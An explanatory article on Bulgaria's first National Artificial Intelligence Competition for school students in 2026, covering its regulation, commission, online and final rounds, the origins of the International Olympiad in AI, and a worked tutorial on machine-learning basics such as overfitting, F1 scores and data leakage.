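# Bulgaria's first National Artificial Intelligence Competition for school students (2026)

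## What the competition was and how it came about

The National Competition in Artificial Intelligence (Национално състезание по изкуствен интелект) is a contest for school students that Bulgaria's Ministry of Education and Science first held in the 2025/2026 school year. It was open to students in grades 8 to 12, who are roughly 14 to 19 years old. They first took a two-hour online test, and more than 100 of the best went on to a six-hour final, held on computers in Plovdiv. The top 16 finalists, plus anyone tied with the sixteenth, formed an extended national team. Bulgaria would later choose eight of them to compete in the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a yearly contest for high-school students, in Abu Dhabi in August 2026.

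The ministry's (МОН's) *Регламент за организирането и провеждането на Националното състезание по изкуствен интелект* ("the regulation") has 38 numbered points. It sets the final for 28 February to 1 March 2026, allows up to 120 finalists, and gives the ministry until 10 February to publish their names. It sets no deadline for announcing the winners, and the exact date of that announcement is hard to establish, partly because of a privacy rule. The ministry must delete students' published results when the school year ends, under its general rules for school olympiads and national competitions, *Правила за организиране и провеждане на ученическите олимпиади и на националните състезания* (2023).

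The regulation lists four aims for the development of students and their teachers: showing skill in AI, applying research methods to hard problems, creative work, and motivation to use modern technology. None of these mentions the international olympiad in Abu Dhabi, but eight of the regulation's 38 points deal with choosing and training a team for it, compared with three for the online round. Team selection therefore seems to be a main reason for the contest.

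### A competition, and not yet an olympiad

The ministry runs two kinds of school contest, apart from those in vocational trades, and the difference between them affects what this one can become. Both are free to enter, and for both the minister approves a calendar before the school year begins and appoints a commission for each subject. But an olympiad always has three rounds, starting with a municipal round that schools hold and mark themselves, followed by a regional and a national round. МОН's *Заповед РД09-2075/26.08.2025 г* (2025), the order that set the calendar for 2025/2026, lists 21 olympiads, from mathematics and physics to Italian and technical drawing.

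Each national competition's regulation sets its rounds. In the same calendar, the music competition has three rounds, the choreography competition has two, and the linguistics competition takes a single weekend in Sofia. The AI competition has two rounds, and the first skips the municipal and regional levels because every student takes the same online test and the commission marks it centrally.

New contests start as national competitions, the level below olympiads. Under МОН's general rules, a new national competition must draw students from 20 regions (Bulgaria has 28) and must not duplicate the content of one already in the calendar. To become an olympiad, a contest must have three rounds, have proved effective, and have run as a national competition without an entry fee for at least three years in a row. If the AI competition takes place every year, it could therefore become an olympiad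 in the 2028/2029 school year at the earliest, and only after adding a municipal and a regional round.

The wait has some merit. An olympiad creates work for schools and regional offices all over the country, and three trial years filter out contests that depend on one enthusiastic group of organisers. The three-round requirement is harder to defend for this subject. In most olympiads a school's own commission writes and marks the municipal round, and probably few Bulgarian schools have a teacher who could write a good machine-learning problem. A central online test avoids that difficulty, but it also removes the stage at which a local teacher would notice a promising student and push them to continue.

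The contest's lower status made little practical difference in 2026. It could still award certificates and a laureate's title, and students could still be selected through it for an international team, as they are through the olympiads in most subjects.

The organisers had little time. The calendar of 26 August 2025 includes national competitions in informatics, information technology, computer modelling and road safety, but none in AI, so the ministry must have added this one after the school year had begun. The order appointing the commission is dated 29 December and cites an internal report of 3 December. Under the general rules, the commission then had 15 working days, until about 20 January, to submit a regulation. The online round had to be over and the list of finalists ready three weeks after that. The final began 61 days after the commission was appointed. In mathematics, by comparison,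 schools had to finish the municipal round by 7 December for a national round in early April.

### Who ran it

The ministry organised the competition with its regional education department in Plovdiv, one of the local offices through which it oversees schools. The department officially hosted the final. Under the regulation, the principal of the Acad. Kiril Popov Mathematics High School, a selective school in the city, was to choose the exact venue. The school also has a long connection to the olympiad team.

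In МОН's *Заповед РД09-3885/29.12.2025 г* (2025), the minister appointed the seven-member National Commission that did the main work. The order lists its chair, Yoan Salambashev, at UNITe, a research centre at Sofia University. Three other members are from the same university: Melania Berbatova, an assistant lecturer, and Maria Nisheva-Pavlova and Trifon Trifonov, a professor and an associate professor at the Faculty of Mathematics and Informatics. The other three work for companies: Kiril Dimitrov at Green Street Bulgaria, Alexis Datseris at the software firm Ontotext, and Miroslav Uzunov at Tendex. The regulation also allowed schoolteachers and researchers from the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences to be members, but judging by the affiliations in the order, the commission has neither.

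МОН's regulation gives these seven people nearly every job in running the competition and preparing the team. They write the rules, the tasks and the marking criteria. They run and mark the online round, decide who reaches the final and choose the jury that marks it. Afterwards they train the extended team, test it and propose the final eight to the minister. This is understandable in a small country where the subject is new, since few people know what the international olympiad demands, and their tasks are likely to resemble the olympiad's. It also means that the same group writes the test and coaches the team, with nobody from outside the group in between.

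Two main safeguards apply to members. They may not take money from students to coach them for competitions, and each must sign a declaration that nothing in their circumstances would compromise fair marking or the secrecy of the tasks. The ban covers only paid coaching, so a member who had trained a finalist for free, in an earlier national team for example, would not break it and would have to deal with the matter under the declaration. This situation could plausibly arise, since the chair had already coached Bulgaria's olympiad students.

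### The olympiad that five Bulgarians founded

Bulgarians also created the contest for which all this prepares students. IOAI's *The World's Best Students in AI Honoured* (2024) gives short biographies of its five founders, most of whom have a background in linguistics competitions. Lora Dineva had organised national linguistics events for over ten years. Elena Marinova co-founded the software company Musala Soft and, in 2017, the European Junior Olympiad in Informatics. Rositsa Dekova is an associate professor at Plovdiv University. Aleksandar Velinov had led Bulgaria's linguistics team almost without a break since the first International Linguistics Olympiad in 2003, and Iva Gumnishka had won a gold medal at that olympiad before starting a company that prepares data for AI systems. Their foundation, LERAI, is named after the initials of Lora, Elena, Rosi, Alex and Iva.

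Velinov told Аз-буки, a Bulgarian education weekly, that they had the idea at the twentieth linguistics olympiad, held in the mountain resort of Bansko in 2023. They first thought of a contest in computational linguistics, the study of how computers can process human language, but soon widened the plan to AI as a whole. Velinov said they wanted something more modern than the existing science olympiads, less confined to fundamental science and closer to what students would encounter at university and afterwards.

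The first edition took place in Bulgaria because of who founded it. Galin Tsokov, then education minister, placed the new contest in the tradition of the international olympiads in informatics and linguistics, which also began in Bulgaria. According to Аз-буки, Burgas, a port on the Black Sea, was already the venue in 2023, and teams from 15 countries had signed up. Аз-буки also reported that the municipality and the ministry backed the event, Velinov chaired the committee behind it, and a local mathematics and science high school hosted it.

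The first International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad, held in Burgas, drew more interest than its organisers expected. They said that new olympiads usually attract 10 to 15 teams, and that the interest forced them to change the venue within the city. An early report from the national news agency BTA, *Bulgaria to Host First AI International Student Olympiad in August*, listed 27 registered teams from 20 countries. By the time BTA published *First International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad Takes Place in Burgas, Sees Record Turnout*, more than 200 participants from nearly 40 countries had registered. According to IOAI's *2024 Bulgaria*, 41 teams competed between 9 and 15 August 2024.

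That first olympiad had two rounds. In the scientific round, teams trained new AI models, with a month for three tasks at home and then eight hours for three more in Burgas. In the practical round, they had four hours to make images and video for a song by the Bulgarian pop singer Maria Ilieva, using existing AI tools. Bulgaria's national competition resembled the scientific round.

### How Bulgaria found its teams before 2026

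As a participant in 2024, Bulgaria could enter two teams of four. The eight students began training in June, about two months before the event, under Salambashev and Radostin Cholakov, who had just left school and was on the way to Stanford University. Аз-буки profiled all eight and mentioned no qualifying contest. The profiles describe a group with strong records elsewhere. Deyan Hadzhi-Manich had a silver medal from the International Olympiad in Informatics. Kalina Ivanova had represented Bulgaria in linguistics the year before, and three others had some background in it. Delyan Boychev, Stoyan Ganchev and Delyan Hristov had done research projects, two of them in AI. Vanesa Kalinkova had come to AI only that year.

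The team's leaders seem to have chosen students already known in linguistics, mathematics and research circles. Another sign of this is that three of the eight attended Plovdiv's mathematics high school, which both leaders had graduated from and which helped host the national final two years later. None of this implies favouritism. Choosing students with a proven record was sensible when the subject was new and there were only a few weeks to prepare, and the team did win medals. But talented students outside those circles had no obvious way to join the team.

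How the 2025 team for Beijing was formed is less clear. It cannot have been selected through the ministry's competition, which did not exist yet.

Bulgaria invented the IOAI but was rather late in setting up a national contest for it. Brazil has held a national AI olympiad since 2021, with three phases that go from learning about AI to data analysis to a project, and sent its best performers to the IOAI in Burgas. Poland chose its 2025 representatives through the second edition of a national olympiad, according to the University of Wrocław's *Olimpiada Sztucznej Inteligencji*. The United Arab Emirates instead picked its 2024 team from the students with the highest IQ scores in its schools.

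The 2026 competition changed how students reached the team. Any student in the eligible grades could sit the test, the criteria were public in advance, and a ranking by points decided who entered the extended team. A student who came seventeenth could see how many points they had missed by. The drawback is that a six-hour exam rewards speed and techniques students already know, whereas research students like Boychev or Ganchev had built their reputations on projects that take months. Whether Bulgaria loses good candidates this way depends on how closely the exam resembles the olympiad, where time is also short.

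### Learning from examples

The tasks in such a contest use machine learning, which means building a program that learns from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote.

Suppose a fruit grower wants a program that tells ripe peaches from unripe ones by their softness, on a scale from 0 to 10. She measures eight peaches and cuts each one open to see whether it is ripe. Those with softness 1, 2, 4 and 5 are unripe. Those with 7, 8 and 9 are ripe, and so is an unusual one with softness 3. The eight measurements and their correct answers are the *training data*. The program that turns a measurement into an answer is the *model*.

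One simple model answers "ripe" for any peach above a certain softness, called the cut-off. The computer tries many cut-offs and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes on the training data. Any value between 5 and 7 does best, so we can assume it picks 6. This model gets seven of the eight peaches right and misses only the odd one. A second model stores all eight peaches and gives any new peach the answer of the stored peach closest to it in softness. It gets all eight training peaches right, because each one is closest to itself.

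Which is better? The grower already knows the answers for those eight peaches, so what counts is how the models do on peaches they have not met. She takes ten new ones, the *test data*, and keeps their correct answers away from both models:

| Softness of new peach | Correct answer | Cut-off at 6 | Closest stored peach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | unripe | right | right |
| 2.2 | unripe | right | right |
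| 2.7 | unripe | right | wrong |
| 2.9 | unripe | right | wrong |
| 3.3 | unripe | right | wrong |
| 4.6 | unripe | right | right |
| 6.3 | unripe | wrong | wrong |
| 7.2 | ripe | right | right |
| 8.1 | ripe | right | right |
| 8.8 | ripe | right | right |

The cut-off scores nine out of ten and the second model scores six. The second model does worse because it generalizes from the odd peach with softness 3 to every peach near it. This is *overfitting*, where a model learns the quirks of its examples along with the real pattern, so it does very well on those examples but fails on new cases.

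The *metric* is the formula that turns answers on the test data into a score. Here it is accuracy, the share of correct answers, so the two models score 90% and 60%. The choice of metric can change what counts as a good model. If 95 of every 100 peaches were ripe, a useless program that labelled everything "ripe" would be 95% accurate, so the grower would want a metric that gives more weight to unripe peaches.

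Larger models work on the same principle. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, has thousands to billions of adjustable numbers instead of the peach model's single cut-off. Training adjusts them step by step to reduce the errors on the examples. With so many numbers, a network can memorise a small set of examples almost completely, so overfitting is a constant risk. Developers usually guard against it by setting aside part of the training data, training on the rest, and checking the model on the part they set aside.

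Another reason to keep the test answers secret in a contest is that contestants who had them could submit them and score 100% without building a model.

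## Entry and the online first round

### Who could enter

Students in grades 8 to 12 could enter from any state, municipal or private school, or from a foreign school in Bulgaria. Bulgarians at schools abroad were not eligible. МОН's regulation also limits entry to three forms of study: ordinary daytime classes, an individual timetable, and independent study, in which a student learns alone and takes exams at a school. This excludes students in other forms that Bulgarian law recognises, including evening, part-time and distance education, and dual training, in which students divide their time between school and an employer. The contest probably lost few strong candidates this way, but it makes little sense to exclude distance learners from a test that everyone takes online.

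Entry was free, as in the olympiads, so for the first round a student needed only a computer, an internet connection and a signed form.

Before competing, each student had to give their school principal a declaration about what the organisers could publish about them. Students aged 16 or over signed it themselves, and a parent or guardian signed for younger ones. The declaration covered publication of the student's result with their full name, school, grade and town, and publication of any photos or video of them. Students could refuse either and still compete.

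A student who does not agree to be named in the published results is listed under a substitute number. This is better than leaving the student out, because the published ranking stays complete and the student can still find their place in it. The school that hosts the final generates the numbers and sends them to the other schools, which give them to their students. But the online round had no host school, and the regulation does not name anyone else to generate the numbers.

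The regulation replaces only the student's name with a number. If a published list still gave the school, grade and town, anyone at a small school could identify its only tenth-grade entrant. The ministry could easily prevent this by leaving out the school as well.

### The two-hour test

The first round was a two-hour test of theory and practical skills on Edu Space, an online platform. It had closed questions, where students choose from given answers, and open ones, where they write their own. In the peach example, a closed question might ask which of the two models was overfitting, and an open one might ask for the accuracy of each. The students with the highest scores, up to 120, qualified for the final.

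Students had little to guide their preparation. The regulation lists topics for the final, including neural networks, computer vision and natural language processing, but none for the online round. Studying the same list would have been sensible, but students would not have known how deep the questions would go.

The exact date of the round is hard to establish because the regulation refers students to the ministry's calendar of national competitions, which originally omitted the AI competition. The test most likely took place in the second half of January or the first days of February, given the commission's late start and the February deadline for naming finalists.

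The Ministry of Education and Science's calendar already had at least one contest for older students every weekend from mid-January to 8 February. The national linguistics competition was in Sofia on 16–18 January, and a winter mathematics competition was in Yambol a week later. The regional linguistics round was on 7 February and the regional mathematics round was the next day. Many of Bulgaria's earlier AI olympiad students had come from these two subjects. A short test that students could take from anywhere was much easier to fit in than another trip.

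The number of entrants, the cut-off score and the questions do not seem to be public. Without the number of entrants, it is impossible to judge how selective the round was. If 150 students took the test, four in five could have qualified, and the cut-off would have been little more than a check that students were serious. If 1,000 did, only about one in eight could have qualified, which would make the cut-off one of the most important decisions in the contest.

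The regulation has a rule for ties for sixteenth place in the final, but none for ties for 120th place in the online round. Since 120 is a maximum, the commission would have to leave out everyone on the tied score or find another way to separate them. The commission marked the first round itself, and the requirements for anonymous work and two independent markers seem to apply only to the final. This matters mainly for open questions, where a marker has to decide how much a partly correct answer is worth.

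### One group for five grades

All entrants took the same test for the same places, so a 14-year-old in grade 8 competed against 18-year-olds about to leave school. The older students had an advantage even if nobody had learned any AI at school. For example, training a neural network relies on derivatives, which measure how quickly one quantity changes as another does, and Bulgarian schools teach them only in the last grades.

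Many other contests separate students by age. Bulgaria's informatics olympiad has five age groups, two of which cover grades 9 to 12, and its information technology olympiad has three. Portugal's AI olympiad, which also selects a team for the IOAI, has three levels for grades 7 to 12, according to ONIA's *Official Regulation*. In Russia, the Talent and Success Foundation's *ICT* (2026) describes an introductory AI stage with three age groups. The youngest group has 90 minutes, and the others have 120.

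A single group across grades is not unusual when choosing a team. Bulgaria's mathematics olympiad has a separate group for each grade in its first two rounds, then puts grades 9 to 12 together in the national round. In the early rounds, organisers want to find and encourage students who do well for their age. By the national round, they need to identify the best students regardless of age, because the international olympiad does not give younger students easier tasks.

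The AI competition put all entrants in a single group from the start, so the commission didn't have to write several tests in a few weeks or compare scores from tests of different difficulty. This mostly disadvantaged the youngest entrants. It also affected a rule meant to help them, under which the top three finalists in each grade receive a certificate. If only three eighth-graders got past the online round, all three would receive one, however they performed in Plovdiv.

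The commission could have kept one test and dealt with this problem by reserving places in the final for each grade. If it had reserved ten places for each of the five grades, the other 70 of the 120 places would still have gone to the highest scorers of any age. This would hardly have weakened the extended national team, because anyone good enough for one of its 16 places should be well inside the top 70.

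### A test that students could take with a chatbot

An online round is cheap and gives a student in a village the same access as one in Sofia, but it also lets students get help. The regulation's rules for the final ban unauthorised devices and copying and provide for supervision, but it has nothing similar for the online round. Any separate instructions the commission gave schools do not seem to be public, so it is unclear whether anyone watched the students or whether the platform tried to detect cheating.

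Almost every entrant was probably used to working with AI, and most probably had access to a chatbot. Nearly 95% of students use AI for their studies, according to the headline of Аз-буки's *Близо 95% от учениците използват изкуствен интелект за учебни цели* (2026). Bulgarian National Television gave the same figure and reported that only 7% of these students had learned to use it in class. Using AI for homework is not cheating, and these figures do not show that anyone cheated in the competition.

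The most relevant evidence on how much AI would have helped comes from MLE-bench, a collection of 75 past machine-learning contests that OpenAI released in October 2024. The contests come from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model, often over several weeks or months. An AI system gets the task description and the data, builds a model by itself, and receives a medal if its score would have earned one against the human entrants. A bronze medal requires finishing in the top 10% to 40%, depending on the contest's size.

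The best system that OpenAI tested at the time won a medal in about 17% of the contests. ML-Master, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reached 29% in June 2025. Its successor reached 56% in January 2026, around the time Bulgarian students were taking their test. In August 2025, OpenAI also announced that its models had achieved a gold-medal score at that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, a competitive programming contest.

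These were specialised set-ups with many hours of computing time, or models that the public could not yet use. A student had only an ordinary chatbot and two hours, but the first-round questions must have been far easier than a Kaggle contest. Chatbots in early 2026 could routinely explain overfitting, calculate a metric or find the error in ten lines of code. The time limit would not have prevented students from using one, because a chatbot can answer a question faster than a student can read it. A high score in the first round is therefore weak evidence of what a student could do alone.

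### What the final could repair

The final in Plovdiv was supervised and students had no access to chatbots, so anyone who had relied on one in the online round would have lost that help. This protects the selection of the national team well, but it doesn't help honest students who had already missed the cut-off.

Suppose 400 students take the online test, and 30 who would have finished below 120th place use a chatbot to get into the top 120. The honest students who would have come 91st to 120th then miss the final and have no way of knowing why. The 30 who used a chatbot probably do badly in Plovdiv, and few if any of them reach the extended team, so the ranking at the top ends up about right.

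Probably very few of those 30 would have made the team, since the final has more than seven places for every place on the extended team. But a short test with theory questions is an imperfect guide to a six-hour practical exam, so a good programmer who was weak on theory could have been among them. The loss is more certain for students who would not have made the team in 2026 anyway. Many students near the cut-off are likely to be young or new to the subject, and reaching the final would give them a reason to carry on. The single age group and the lack of supervision therefore hurt some of the same students.

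One solution is to allow every kind of help. The Ukrainian Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence's *UOAI 2026* describes a two-week first stage of multiple-choice questions in which students can use any resources. Another Ukrainian contest, described in A+'s *National AI Olympiad*, kept its opening multiple-choice round on basic digital and media literacy open from 17 December 2025 to 31 January 2026. Allowing all help means that honest students are not at a disadvantage. But if everyone can use a chatbot, the scores are a poor measure of who is best, so this works only when the next stage has room for nearly everyone who makes an effort.

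Bulgaria had a fixed number of computers and places in Plovdiv, so it needed a reliable ranking. It would have been better for students to take the same online test at school, with a teacher in the room. The teacher would not need to know any machine learning, and schools already had to collect the consent forms. A student whose school was unwilling to host the test could be excluded, so the regional education departments would also have to offer a room.

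### Sweden's qualifier

Sweden's AI olympiad used practical tasks from the beginning. It ran its 2026 qualifier on Kattis, a platform that scores submitted work automatically, and let students improve their work and submit it again. In the provisional standings from AI-olympiaden (2026), there are seven tasks worth 100 points each and 42 entries, 26 of which scored points. The top four show how differently students used their attempts:

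| Place | Total score (out of 700) | Attempts on all tasks | Score on task D | Attempts on task D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 660.22 | 482 | 83.22 | 103 |
| 2 | 634.96 | 207 | 69.48 | 117 |
| 3 | 631.28 | 72 | 67.15 | 24 |
| 4 | 546.44 | 60 | 67.28 | 10 |

In a two-hour test, 482 attempts would mean one every 15 seconds, so the qualifier was probably open for much longer. A longer round is closer to how people do machine learning, where they build a model, measure it and try to improve it. Persistence seems to have helped the winner, but it did not always make much difference. On task D, the student in second place made 117 attempts and scored only about two points more than the one in fourth place, who made ten.

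Each time a submission is scored, the score reveals something about the secret answers. With the ten test peaches, a contestant could submit a guess for each, then change one guess at a time and see whether the accuracy rose or fell. After at most eleven submissions they would know every answer without building a model. This is much harder with thousands of test cases, but a contestant can still gradually fit a model to the test data, which is another form of overfitting. The usual remedy is to base the final ranking on separate data for which contestants never see a score. The Swedish standings carry a notice that they are not final, but it does not specify whether the organisers planned to use separate data.

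The Swedish format does not solve the problem of chatbots either. It may make it worse, since an AI system can submit a solution, read the score and try again hundreds of times. Organisers can examine the record of attempts, but it is hard to interpret. For example, the winner got full marks on one task at the first attempt, which a strong student can do honestly.

The Swedish format is also harder on beginners. A third of the Swedish entries show no attempt at any task, whereas almost anyone can answer a few closed questions. Bulgaria's mix of question types was probably the better choice for a new contest meant to attract students from all over the country. Adding one automatically scored task would have helped the commission judge who was ready for six hours of practical work.

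## The six-hour final in Plovdiv and its three tasks

### The exam room

On the weekend of the final, students from all five grades had six hours for the same three practical tasks, each worth 100 points. In a practical task, a student usually writes a program, uses it to train a model and submits the result. Students could divide the six hours among the tasks as they chose, even spending four on a single one. The first day of the 2025 international olympiad had the same format.

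All students worked on computers provided by the host and could not use their own laptops, calculators, smart watches or other electronic devices. A personal laptop could hold prewritten code or even a language model that runs offline, and its speed would depend on what the student's family could afford.

МОН's regulation does not specify how powerful the host's computers had to be. This matters because neural networks usually train many times faster on a GPU, a chip originally made for graphics that does thousands of calculations at once. Under the rules of IOAI (2025), all contestants in Beijing had identical GPUs with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. Few schools own a hundred computers like that, so the commission probably had to rent GPUs over the internet or set tasks that an ordinary computer could handle. Its choice does not seem to be public.

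The main programming language was Python. The regulation gives five examples of the libraries, or collections of ready-made code, that students could use with it:

- NumPy stores numbers in grids and does arithmetic on a whole grid at once.
- Pandas loads tables, then sorts, filters and combines them.
- Scikit-learn has ready-made models of the simpler kinds, and tools for splitting data and calculating metrics.
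- PyTorch builds and trains neural networks. It works out how each adjustable number should change to reduce the error.
- TensorFlow does the same job as PyTorch, with different commands.

TensorFlow is a slightly awkward choice for a contest that selects an olympiad team. The 2025 olympiad had PyTorch but neither TensorFlow nor Keras, the simplified set of commands most people use with TensorFlow. IOAI's *Second version of the Contest Rules is here* (2025) explains that the organisers avoided libraries that automate too much of building a network. A student could therefore reach the extended team using TensorFlow and then have to switch to PyTorch during a training period of at most 15 days. It was fair to let finalists use what they knew, since most would not go to the olympiad, but the commission should warn future entrants about the difference.

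Students could open only websites on a list the commission drew up in advance, all of them official documentation for programming languages and libraries. Documentation explains what each command does, usually with short examples. Most of it is in English, which is harder for 14-year-olds than for 18-year-olds. The 2025 olympiad's list included a translation site, and Bulgaria could easily add one.

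The documentation rule also affected *pretrained models*, which are networks already trained on a large collection of images or text. When a student has only a few hundred examples, adapting a pretrained model usually works much better than training a network from scratch. Contestants in Beijing could not download any during the contest, but they could use those that came with the installed libraries. The regulation does not mention pretrained models, so students in Plovdiv presumably depended on whatever the commission had put on the computers.

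The head of the host institution, the commission, and an official from the regional department or the ministry supervised the exam. Anyone who used a forbidden device, copied, or gave answers to someone else had to leave, and the jury would not mark their work. The invigilators and either the school's principal or a member of the commission had to sign a report of the incident. The regulation has no milder penalty. Disqualification is reasonable for a hidden phone, but copying is harder to judge because Python code on two screens looks much alike from a distance. The olympiad monitored and recorded contestants' screens in 2025, so its scientific committee had recordings to check. The Bulgarian regulation does not mention recording.

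The work was anonymous. The host had to replace names with codes electronically and restore them later, following the commission's procedure. Anonymity is an important protection in a small community where markers may have taught some of the finalists. Typed code also reveals much less about its author than handwriting does.

The regulation does not provide for a practice session. The olympiad gave contestants an hour and a half before the first contest to get used to the room and the system. A student who has only programmed on one laptop at home can easily lose half an hour learning an unfamiliar editor. With a whole weekend available, there was probably time for a practice session in Plovdiv too.

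### What students had to be able to do

The regulation gives a non-exhaustive list of five areas for the tasks: classical machine learning, neural networks, data processing, computer vision and natural language processing. The commission could therefore have set tasks in other areas too. The regulation does not break the areas down, but tasks from other contests show what each involves. An unofficial collection, *awesome ioai tasks*, briefly describes dozens of them from the international olympiad and national selections.

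Classical machine learning covers models other than neural networks, such as the cut-off and the closest stored peach in the earlier example. A student has to choose a model that suits the data, adjust its settings and measure how well it does. One contest asked students to predict basketball players' shooting percentages from a table. At the 2024 olympiad, students could not change the model, only the *features*, the measurements it receives. Good features can make a large difference. For example, a model with a single cut-off cannot reliably tell wide photographs from tall ones if its only feature is the width. If the feature is the width divided by the height, a cut-off of 1 can separate them all correctly.

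Data processing means making the examples usable. Tables often have missing values, repeated rows, or the same quantity in both grams and kilograms. Students have to find these problems and decide how to handle each one. In one task, they had to model a pendulum's motion with some of the measurements missing. Almost every other task also involves data processing, and beginners tend to underestimate how much time it takes.

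For neural networks, a student has to put together the layers, choose what error the network should reduce, write the loop that shows it examples and adjusts it, and notice when training has gone wrong. One contest asked students to repair a damaged copy of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The damage was in its *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside the model. Someone who knew only the commands for training a network would have struggled, because the repair depends on understanding what the numbers are for.

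Computer vision works with images, which a computer stores as grids of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. Students may have to sort images into classes, find an object in them, or mark every pixel that belongs to it. In past contests, they have had to build a coin detector from scratch and find a way to tell real photographs from generated ones. In Burgas in 2024, they had to alter an image generator so that whenever someone asked for a cow, it produced a picture with both a cow and a hydrant.

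Natural language processing does the same for text. Students turn words into numbers and then classify, match or translate them. In one at-home task for the Burgas olympiad, teams had to adapt a language model to text in cipher from an unknown language. In other contests, students had to work out where a missing word belonged in a sentence, or label pieces of code as easy, medium or hard.

With only three tasks, the commission could not give each of the five areas its own task. It may have followed the format of the olympiad in Burgas, which had one task each in machine learning, computer vision and language. Data processing and neural networks would then have been covered within those tasks.

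### The tasks are not public

The three tasks from Plovdiv do not seem to have been published. The regulation doesn't require the commission to publish them, but the commission's chair or the host school must keep the students' work and the score sheets until the end of the school year.

The international olympiad is much more open. IOAI released the statements, solutions and test data for six tasks from its 2025 contest, under a licence that lets anyone share and adapt them. The tasks include "Radar", "Chicken Counting", "Restroom Icon Matching" and "Antique Painting Authentication". IOAI (2026) also promised to release the 2026 tasks and data within six weeks of the contest, and IOAI's *Call For Tasks* for the following year links to the tasks from 2024 to 2026.

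Bulgaria should do the same. Students at schools that sent several finalists to Plovdiv can ask them what the tasks were like, which gives them an advantage over students from towns that sent nobody. Publishing the tasks would also let teachers and researchers outside the commission judge how good they were. There may be obstacles, such as data owned by a company that allowed their use only in the exam. Wanting to reuse the tasks would be a poor reason to keep them secret, since more than 100 students have already seen them.

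The commission would then need new tasks every year, which is a lot of work for seven people. The olympiad shares this work among many contributors. According to IOAI, teams from Peking University, Shenzhen University and Beihang University, as well as individual researchers, wrote tasks for 2025. Bulgaria could also invite tasks from outside the commission, especially from former contestants who are now at university and no longer eligible to compete.

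### One task from start to finish

Innopolis University in Russia set a smaller contest task that illustrates the steps of solving an olympiad problem. Students have to tell sports news from esports (competitive video gaming) news. They train a model on the articles provided, then run it on a table of new ones. They submit a file that gives a class for each new article's identifier: 1 for sports, 2 for esports and 0 for everything else.

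This version is simplified, and its numbers are made up. It has two classes, esports and everything else. The student gets 4,000 labeled training articles, 200 of them about esports, and has to classify 1,000 new ones. The metric is the F1 score.

The student should start by working out what the metric rewards. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 new articles are about esports. A program that answers "no" every time has an accuracy of 95%, like the one that called every peach ripe, although it has found nothing. F1 avoids this problem by combining two other measures:

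- *Precision* is the share of the articles labelled esports that really are about esports.
- *Recall* is the share of the real esports articles that the model found.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model finds 40 of the 50 esports articles but also labels 20 others as esports by mistake. Its precision is 40/60, or about 0.67, and its recall is 40/50, or 0.80, which gives an F1 of about 0.73. It has made 30 mistakes (20 false alarms and 10 missed articles), so its accuracy is 97%, only two percentage points better than the useless program. The useless program has a recall of 0 and, by convention, an F1 of 0.

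F1 is always closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a model can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them. A program that answers "yes" every time has a perfect recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05. The ordinary average of these is over 0.5, but the F1 is only about 0.10.

The next step is a *baseline*, a very simple solution to compare everything else with. Here it could be a rule that labels an article as esports if it contains "esports" or the name of one of three popular games. This takes ten minutes and needs no training. The student should immediately use it to produce a complete file in the right format, so they have something to hand in if everything else fails.

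To find out how good the baseline is, the student sets aside 1,000 of the 4,000 training articles as *validation data* and keeps the other 3,000 for training. The validation data should include 50 of the 200 esports articles, so that the share of esports is the same as in the full set.

The first real model could count how often each word appears in an article and learn which words point to esports. Scikit-learn can do this in a few lines of code. The model gives each article a score between 0 and 1 and normally labels it as esports if the score is above 0.5. Because so few articles are about esports, this cut-off tends to miss too many of them, so the student tries a lower one.

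After that, it helps to read the mistakes. Perhaps the false alarms are mostly reviews of new video games, and the missed articles describe esports matches in ordinary sporting language, with coaches and finals. The student could then let the model count pairs of words as well, because "prize pool" says more than "prize" and "pool" do separately. The results on the validation data might look like this:

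| Solution | Esports articles found (of 50) | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 95.0% | 0 |
| Keyword rule | 20 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 96.5% | 0.53 |
| Word counts, cut-off 0.5 | 30 | 8 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 97.2% | 0.68 |
| Word counts, lower cut-off | 40 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 97.0% | 0.73 |
| Word pairs added | 43 | 12 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 98.1% | 0.82 |

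Lowering the cut-off raised F1 from 0.68 to 0.73, but accuracy fell slightly, so a student judging by accuracy would have rejected the better version. With only 50 esports articles, finding one more raises F1 by about 0.01, so a gain of that size could easily be luck.

Finally, the student retrains the best version on all 4,000 articles, runs it on the new ones and writes the file. Before handing it in, they should check that it has 1,000 rows, that the identifiers match and that the number of "yes" answers is plausible. The model labelled 55 of the validation articles "yes", so 400 among the new articles would almost certainly mean there was an error.

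### Common mistakes and their signs

An overfitted model scores much higher on the articles it trained on than on the validation data, for example an F1 of 0.99 compared with 0.70. It might have learned to link a journalist's name to esports because that journalist wrote four of the esports articles. The student can choose a simpler model or make the current one ignore rare words. With a neural network, they can also stop training when the validation score stops improving.

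*Leakage* is harder to notice because it makes the results look better. It happens when a model learns from information that it would not have about a new case. Suppose the student copies each esports article ten times to help the model with the rare class, and only then sets aside the validation data. Copies of the same article end up in both the training and validation data, so the model is tested on articles it was trained on. The validation F1 jumps to 0.97, while the score on new articles stays around 0.75. The usual sign is a sudden large improvement from a small change. Setting aside the validation data before doing anything else prevents this.

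Identifiers can cause leakage too. If the training file lists all the esports articles last, a model trained on the identifiers will learn that high numbers mean esports. It will do extremely well on the validation data but badly on new articles in random order. Students should remove any column with no sensible connection to the answer.

When students use the wrong metric, it is often out of habit, since accuracy is the default for many models in Scikit-learn. The sign of this mistake is a model that seems to score well but almost never predicts the rare answer. A student can catch it in a minute by counting how often the model predicts each answer.

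Starting with a large model is probably the most damaging mistake a student can make in a six-hour exam. If a neural network takes 40 minutes to train on the host's computer, two hours allow only three attempts, and a typing error that stops the program at the end of a run wastes one of them. The word-count model trains in seconds, so the student can try dozens of versions. Having nothing to hand in after an hour is a sign of trouble. A student who wants to use a large model should first run it on 100 articles to check that the program works, then work on another task while it trains.

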